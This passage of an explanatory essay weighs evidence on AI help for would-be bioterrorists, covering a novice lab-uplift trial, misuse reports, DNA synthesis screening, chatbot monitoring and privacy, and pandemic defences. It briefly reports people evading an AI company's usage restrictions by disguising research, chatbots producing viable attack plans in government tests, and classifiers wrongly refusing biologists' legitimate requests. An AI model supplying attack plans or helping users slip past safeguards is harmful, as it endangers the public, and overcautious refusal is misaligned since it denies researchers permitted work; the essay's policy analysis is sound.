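Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to answer this question in the summer of 2025 with the trial whose result Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict. Earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. For the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience from around Boston, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

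The participants could work for up to 156 hours over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They did harmless exercises that required some of the same skills as dangerous work. Nobody taught them anything except safety and, before the groups were formed, how to use AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

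The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the core task that most people managed | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Completed that task, among people who attended nearly every session | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

AI did not help people finish the whole sequence. The difference in the last row is statistically significant, since a difference at least that large would occur only about 2.5% of the time if AI had no effect. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, each in two ways, so one result like this could easily be luck. People with AI also completed this task about six days sooner, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. That count is weaker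 evidence than it seems, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones.

Participants with AI asked it an average of 23 questions a day, but the models frequently gave wrong answers on one core task. People who used AI more were also no more likely to complete the task that most participants completed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

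### What "no significant difference" rules out

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore did not show that AI has no effect, since the result is compatible with AI reducing success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial is stronger evidence against very large effects than against smaller ones. Its result is nearly forty times as likely if AI had no effect as if AI raised the success rate fivefold, but less than three times as likely as if AI doubled it. A standard calculation gives a range for the success rate with AI from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. Righetti's dangerous scenario assumed that AI would raise science graduates' success by ten points, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not help these novices that much. Graduates might have done better, and Righetti's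 scenario gives them three months.

The range is wide because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% would complete them without AI and 40% with it. The trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if AI had raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had raised it to about 17%.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. This analysis suggests that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect was positive. They chose this method after the trial, partly because so few people had finished, so the result needs confirming. It is still the best available estimate of how much mid-2025 AI helped novices in a laboratory, and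 a modest benefit is more plausible than none.

Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior researchers, assumed in his model that only 1% of science graduates could do the necessary laboratory work without AI. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, although they had less training than science graduates. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial's tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the laboratory was already set up. But the laboratory work may be less of a barrier than he assumed, even without AI.

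### A much larger effect at a computer

AI helps novices far more with work done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of such tasks in biology, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also report that the leading model in one test of specialised laboratory problems answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

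These results are compatible with the laboratory trial. On a computer task, participants can often hand in what the AI produced, so the study measures the AI's ability as much as theirs. In a laboratory, a person given a correct answer still has to recognise that it is correct, carry it out, and notice when something goes wrong. A novice may also not know what to ask, whereas the people who write test questions for AI are usually experts who include the relevant facts.

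Robots could narrow this gap. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot successfully followed instructions written by an OpenAI model. A person using such a robot would need less manual skill, but would still have to obtain it and keep it working.

### How the dispute looks now

Peppin and colleagues' claim that AI adds little to an internet search was a fair summary in 2024, but later evidence shows that it no longer holds for computer tasks. Their point that physical work is a barrier has held up better, since more than nine in ten people in each group of the Active Site trial failed to complete the core tasks.

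Brent and McKelvey were right that AI can give expert-level answers. The trial also partly supports them against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected one core task to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The models' wrong answers on another task were errors in written knowledge, the kind that better models are most likely to fix. But if current models had already removed most of the difficulty, as Brent and McKelvey's argument suggests, many more people in the AI group should have finished.

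These results all concern models from 2025. Two new models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. Companies have since released much stronger models. A trial that takes a year to plan, run and publish will describe models that people have stopped using, so its result is better read as a minimum for how much current AI helps than as an estimate. The newer models may still not help much in the laboratory, but the Active Site trial can't show that.

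### Volunteers and attackers

The volunteers also differed from real attackers. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. They could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined attacker could spend years on the work, take a course or find a collaborator. But the volunteers had a working laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up, obtain supplies without attracting attention and join all the steps together. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had years and plenty of money.

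Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. They think experts would mostly gain speed and help with problems, and organised groups could act on better information more easily than a lone attacker. In Righetti's model, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the present danger. Even a small uplift for them could matter more than a large uplift for beginners. But of the studies described here, only OpenAI's 2024 study set out to test many such people, and it tested only written answers.

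The Active Site data do not show that people with more biology experience gained more from AI. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because nearly all the participants were beginners and the researchers could make the comparison for only one task.

### Misuse so far

AI companies also look for misuse among their own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biological cases in the report, all involving research that could have peaceful or harmful uses. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

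*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request, though it accepted that such work could also lead to better vaccines and treatments.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use its models and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic did not name them, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do. The concealment is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone was planning an attack, because a scientist may also hide the purpose of harmless research to avoid an overcautious filter.

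These cases are not much like the lone attacker in Righetti's model. A person who applies for a grant expects an institution to read about the work and fund it, so if the purpose was harmful, a government programme seems a likelier explanation than a small group. Anthropic described the cases in its report as the most notable and novel it had found, so five isn't a count of all attempts, and the company can't count those it missed. According to WDBO, an American radio station, none of the cases involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

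The evidence that terrorists use AI for ordinary violence is stronger. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) reports that Boko Haram uses AI in planning attacks, in combat and in everyday work. Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests which found that widely used chatbots could produce viable attack plans.

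This kind of misuse could make ordinary attacks more frequent or more likely to succeed. But people carried out shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed, and arrest records include no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether an attacker's use of a chatbot made a difference.

### Predictions about a first major attack

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, helped write the 2024 paper that found the popular fears unsupported. In October 2026 he and his colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. The two papers are consistent, because evidence can be too weak to support a confident fear and still justify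 preparing for the danger.

In the study, a "major" event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the researchers took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. The study covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks, the dangers that AI companies and government institutes already test for most.

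Casper also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't watch what people do with it or ban them. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests and close accounts.

The prediction is plausible, since attackers have good reason to choose the model least likely to stop them, but it would be hard to disprove. If someone used a closed model that had seemed well protected, people would probably decide afterwards that its protection had been poor. Specifying in advance which models count as well protected would make the prediction easier to test.

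The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is also very low compared with the attacks that Myhrvold and Bostrom fear. Under the historical power law, attacks that kill at least a million people are about a million times rarer than attacks that kill at least 50. A first major AI-enabled attack would therefore be strong evidence that AI can help terrorists, but much weaker evidence that a few people could use it to kill millions.

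## Screening gene-synthesis customers and AI users

Bostrom's Panopticon would monitor everyone because anyone might be the attacker. A narrower approach is to check the people who ask for things an attacker would need. For biological attacks, governments and companies have concentrated on firms that make DNA to order and firms that run advanced AI models.

### How DNA makers check orders

Laboratories order synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops. Before making the DNA, a careful supplier checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards largely agree on how to screen customers. Under these standards, the supplier verifies every customer's identity.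 If the software flags an order, staff also check that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for that DNA. If they aren't satisfied, they refuse the order and may report it.

Many gene-synthesis suppliers have voluntarily screened customers for years, partly because they need such checks to comply with export controls in over 50 countries, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains. Governments are now writing their own screening rules.

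| | Position in December 2026 | Who must comply | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Laboratories with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Nobody by law | None |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; later, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly global revenue |

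The American policy requires federally funded laboratories to buy from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services they use will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The rules also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the federal standards institute, NIST, will test the screening services, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves.

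A bill before Congress, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for the gene-synthesis industry. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement for screening and recordkeeping (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

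The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* asks for similar checks. Suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In July 2026, ministers promised in a progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, to decide within a year whether to make the guidance law. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August that they were considering new legislation. The European proposal was still waiting for formal scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council in June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to be adopted in 2027.

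### Is DNA screening worth its cost?

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years. It estimates net benefits of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from a screening condition on EU research funding, and €4.6 billion from a law covering everyone. The law would bring €6 of benefits for every €1 of cost, which implies a cost of about €0.9 billion a year. That includes the cost of research that scientists would delay, change, abandon or move abroad because of the checks. RAND assumed that checking the customer behind each flagged order would cost €100, though some companies report paying only $20. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found a lower return of £3.50 for every £1.

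These ratios look more precise than they are. Most of the cost is ordinary business expense, which analysts can estimate from what companies pay now. The benefit depends on how often disasters would otherwise happen and how many of them screening would stop, and nobody has measured either. RAND acknowledges that its results are sensitive to these assumptions. Its funders include Sentinel Bio, a charity that works to prevent pandemics and so has a view on the question.

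The break-even formula gives a rough check. Suppose screening costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk of an attack that would kill a million people. At $7 million per life, it pays for itself if such an attack would otherwise happen at least once every 700 years:

$1 billion ÷ ($7 trillion × 0.1) ≈ 0.14% a year

Righetti's model implies about one epidemic of that size every 1,300 years at present, and one every 190 years with the AI he is worried about. Screening falls somewhat short today on his figures, but passes easily with that AI. It fails badly on the historical power law, which gives one attack in 60,000 years. RAND also counts laboratory accidents that screening might prevent, which strengthens the case for screening even if there are no terrorists.

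Screening rules burden some organisations more than others. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the American policy but expects it to give university biosafety officers a great deal of extra work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may end up with less competition. Free tools should help, such as the open-source screening software from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, described in *Closing the implementation gap*.

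### What AI companies do with conversations

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues list other safeguards, such as leaving sensitive data out of a model's training, restricting who can use it, and screening the requests it receives and the biological sequences it produces. For chatbots, companies run separate programs called classifiers, which read a conversation as it happens and can block an answer. Companies can also ban the account, have staff read the conversation, or call the police.

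Some companies also offer different versions of an AI model to different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, so Anthropic in effect screens these users rather than their questions.

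The next table summarises what Anthropic and OpenAI told ordinary users in the policies they published in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read a conversation | Designated staff, to enforce the rules on use or with the user's consent | A small team of trained reviewers, if software detects a plan to hurt others |
| How long a deleted chat is kept | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties |
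| How long a flagged chat is kept | Up to two years, and the classifier's scores up to seven | No fixed limit |
| When the authorities are told | When the law requires it, or to protect someone's health or safety | When the law requires it, or when reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |

It is hard for AI companies to decide when to report a user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent conversations but didn't report it, because it saw no imminent plan. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada. OpenAI then said it would report such cases more readily. A lower threshold for reporting might have saved those people, but it also means that more users will be reported for writing fiction or venting their anger.

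### Who pays in privacy

Checks on gene-synthesis customers affect relatively few people, nearly all of them professionals who expect some regulation. Their orders can reveal trade secrets but usually little about their private lives. Checks on people who apply to use Mythos are similar, and both are forms of targeted screening.

Automated monitoring of chats resembles bulk surveillance because software scans every conversation without prior suspicion, and people tell chatbots things they would tell few others. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and that in a given week about 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning.

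If monitoring bothers each of 800 million users as much as losing $10 a year would, the total harm is $8 billion a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied that AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening together would save at least 850 lives a year if AI became very helpful to novices. At $7 million per life, that is worth about $6 billion. The loss of privacy would be about a third larger than the benefit, though the 850 is a minimum. The $10 is a guess, and it should cover only the harm that monitoring adds, because a company that stores its users' chats has taken some of their privacy before any classifier reads them.

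Errors are a problem here too, because would-be mass murderers are so rare that nearly everyone flagged will be innocent. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that an early classifier system caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A later version refused about 0.05%. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so refusing 0.05% of them would mean 1.25 million refusals a day. The main advantage of this kind of check over the mass screening considered earlier is that an automatic refusal does much less harm than an investigation. An innocent user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and no one has to open a file on them.

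A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate of wrongful refusals among the people who most need the answers. Suppose the software refuses 0.05% of all requests. If biologists send 0.1% of requests and receive half of the refusals, it refuses a quarter of what they ask. Some of them are developing vaccines, so delaying their work can also lead to deaths. Letting biologists apply for access would spare many of them these refusals, but it would help a well-known institute more than an independent researcher or a laboratory in a poor country that an American company has never heard of.

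Records can also be used for purposes that nobody mentioned when collecting them. In 2025 an American court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. It later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. AI companies' classifiers already look for fraud and other crimes as well as biological weapons, and a government could press the companies to add political offences. DNA records are less tempting, but they are kept for eight years, which is long enough for a government with different aims to take office.

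### Checking without reading

Cryptography can remove some of this cost. SecureDNA, a free screening system, checks a DNA order without seeing it. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. In simplified form:

1. The supplier's computer divides the order into short pieces and turns each into a number, *h*.
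2. It disguises *h* by raising it to a random secret power, *r*, and sends the result to SecureDNA's servers.
3. The servers raise what they receive to their own secret power, *k*, and send it back. No single server knows the whole of *k*.
4. The supplier's computer removes *r*, which leaves *h* raised to the power *k*: ((*h*^*r*)^*k*)^(1/*r*) = *h*^*k*.
5. It compares the result with a database in which every hazardous piece has been through the same process.

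The arithmetic uses remainders, as a clock does, so recovering *h* from the answer is impractical. Two results match only if the original pieces match. SecureDNA therefore never learns what the customer ordered, and the supplier never sees the list of hazards, which could be dangerous if misused. Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made.

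The encryption protects the customer's secrets from the screening service but not from the supplier, who must know what to make and where to send it. Customers must also still have their identities checked. But the encryption lets a central body help screen orders worldwide without building a database of customers' research.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) generalise the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They want people to be able to use information for one agreed purpose and no other. An airport sniffer dog does roughly this, since it reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else in the suitcase. The paper divides the task into five parts. Input privacy lets someone process data without seeing it, and output privacy stops anyone working out the data from the result. Input and output verification let people check that the data and the calculation are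 genuine. Flow governance determines who can change the rules.

An AI company could apply this by running its classifier inside sealed hardware that releases only a yes or a no. Outside auditors could confirm which classifier was running, and several independent bodies would have to agree before the company could look for anything new. This would partly answer Nielsen's request for provably beneficial surveillance. Its main benefit would be to stop the checks from spreading to other purposes. It would not address errors, because innocent people flagged by the classifier would still be refused, and someone would still have to read the conversation before calling the police.

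### Models that nobody can monitor

Screening users doesn't work for open-weight AI models, because people run them on their own computers. Open release is common for biological AI tools. Chan and colleagues cite a review of 57 leading tools, in which 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools the reviewers classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

If open models eventually match today's closed ones, monitoring the closed ones only delays terrorists' access to those capabilities. Under the earlier estimate that AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year without safeguards, a six-month delay would save up to 25,000 lives on average. But each delay provides this benefit only once, and users lose privacy for as long as the monitoring continues.

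The objection is much weaker against DNA screening, because someone who gets advice from an open model still needs physical materials. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the virologist Kaelber (2026) argues that AI won't let people make viruses without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. He doubts that stronger chatbot safeguards would do much to prevent biological attacks, and thinks the most important defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

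### Defences that need no names

Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection protect people regardless of who the attacker is or which AI model he used. They also work against natural disease and laboratory accidents. According to 王, the biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall, commenting on the new American rules, said DNA screening is necessary but only one measure among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

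A standard model of epidemics shows why even imperfect measures can help a lot. If each infected person infects two others at first, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease. If cleaner air prevents 30% of infections, each person initially infects 1.4 others, and the share falls to about 51%. If a second measure, such as a partly effective vaccine, prevents 30% of the remaining infections, each person infects only 0.98 others and the outbreak dies out, though neither measure would have stopped it alone.

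Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak twenty days sooner means facing 1/32 as many cases. The UK government reports that it now tests wastewater from 31 sites for 12 pathogens. Laboratories at 18 hospital sites can identify the cause of a severe respiratory infection in about seven hours, compared with two or three days for standard tests. Wastewater mixes the waste of thousands of people, so a positive result doesn't identify anyone. Hospital samples are tested to detect disease rather than to find suspects, but they come from individual patients and need the usual medical confidentiality.

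The best evidence on the cost of ventilation comes from its effect on ordinary illness. In *Risk of sick leave associated with outdoor air supply rate*, Milton and colleagues (2000) studied 3,720 employees of a large manufacturer in Massachusetts. They attributed 35% of office workers' short-term sick leave in less ventilated areas to the lower supply of fresh air, and estimated that better ventilation could save a net $400 per employee per year. The study covers one company and didn't assign people to buildings at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. But if the estimate is roughly right, better ventilation would save the employer money even without an attack or pandemic.

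Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that about 8.3 million fewer people would have died of Covid-19 if a vaccine had been available within 100 days. Their model covers a disease that vaccines worked well against, and the next one may be harder. UKHSA, the British health protection agency, puts the return on its whole budget at £7.20 for every £1, with a range from £5 to £21. The agency made this estimate itself by averaging results from 117 papers on all kinds of health protection, so it doesn't show what extra spending on preparing for an attack would achieve.

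### The price of a year of life

The best-known estimate for the worst attacks is in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They supposed that spending $250 billion over a century on stronger health systems would reduce the risk of human extinction from biotechnology by 1%. Their formula is

cost per year of life saved = *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

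where *C* is the cost, *N* the chance of extinction in a century without the spending, *L* the years of life lost, and *R* the share of the risk removed. They used three methods to estimate *N*: a survey of experts, a calculation based on laboratory accidents, and a power law fitted to past attacks. For *L* they used 10^16, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later.

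The second column below gives three of their results. The third column applies the same formula to the eight billion people alive today, assuming each would lose 40 years.

| Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life, future people included | Cost per year of life, present people only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $0.13 | $3,900 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $5 | $156,000 |
| 1 in 625,000 | $1,600 | $49 million |

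If American regulators accept spending $1 million to $10 million to save a life, they accept roughly $25,000 to $250,000 per year of life. By that standard, every result in the second column is very good value. In the third column, the spending is excellent value at the highest probability, acceptable at the middle one and far too expensive at the lowest. Readers who doubt that possible future people should count equally, or who distrust a survey that put the chance at one in 50, can therefore reject the conclusion even if the arithmetic is correct.

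The 1% reduction is also an assumption, and if the true figure were 0.1%, the cost per year of life would be ten times as high. But the calculation leaves out the benefits of preventing smaller epidemics, which stronger health systems would do far more often. Those benefits could justify much of the $250 billion even at the lowest probability in the table.

Bostrom would point out that these defences cover fewer threats than surveillance does. A vaccine is no use against a bomb that anyone can build, and cleaner air stops only airborne threats. But these defences do address the danger that Righetti models, a deliberately started epidemic, and they reduce deaths without requiring anyone to identify the attacker first.
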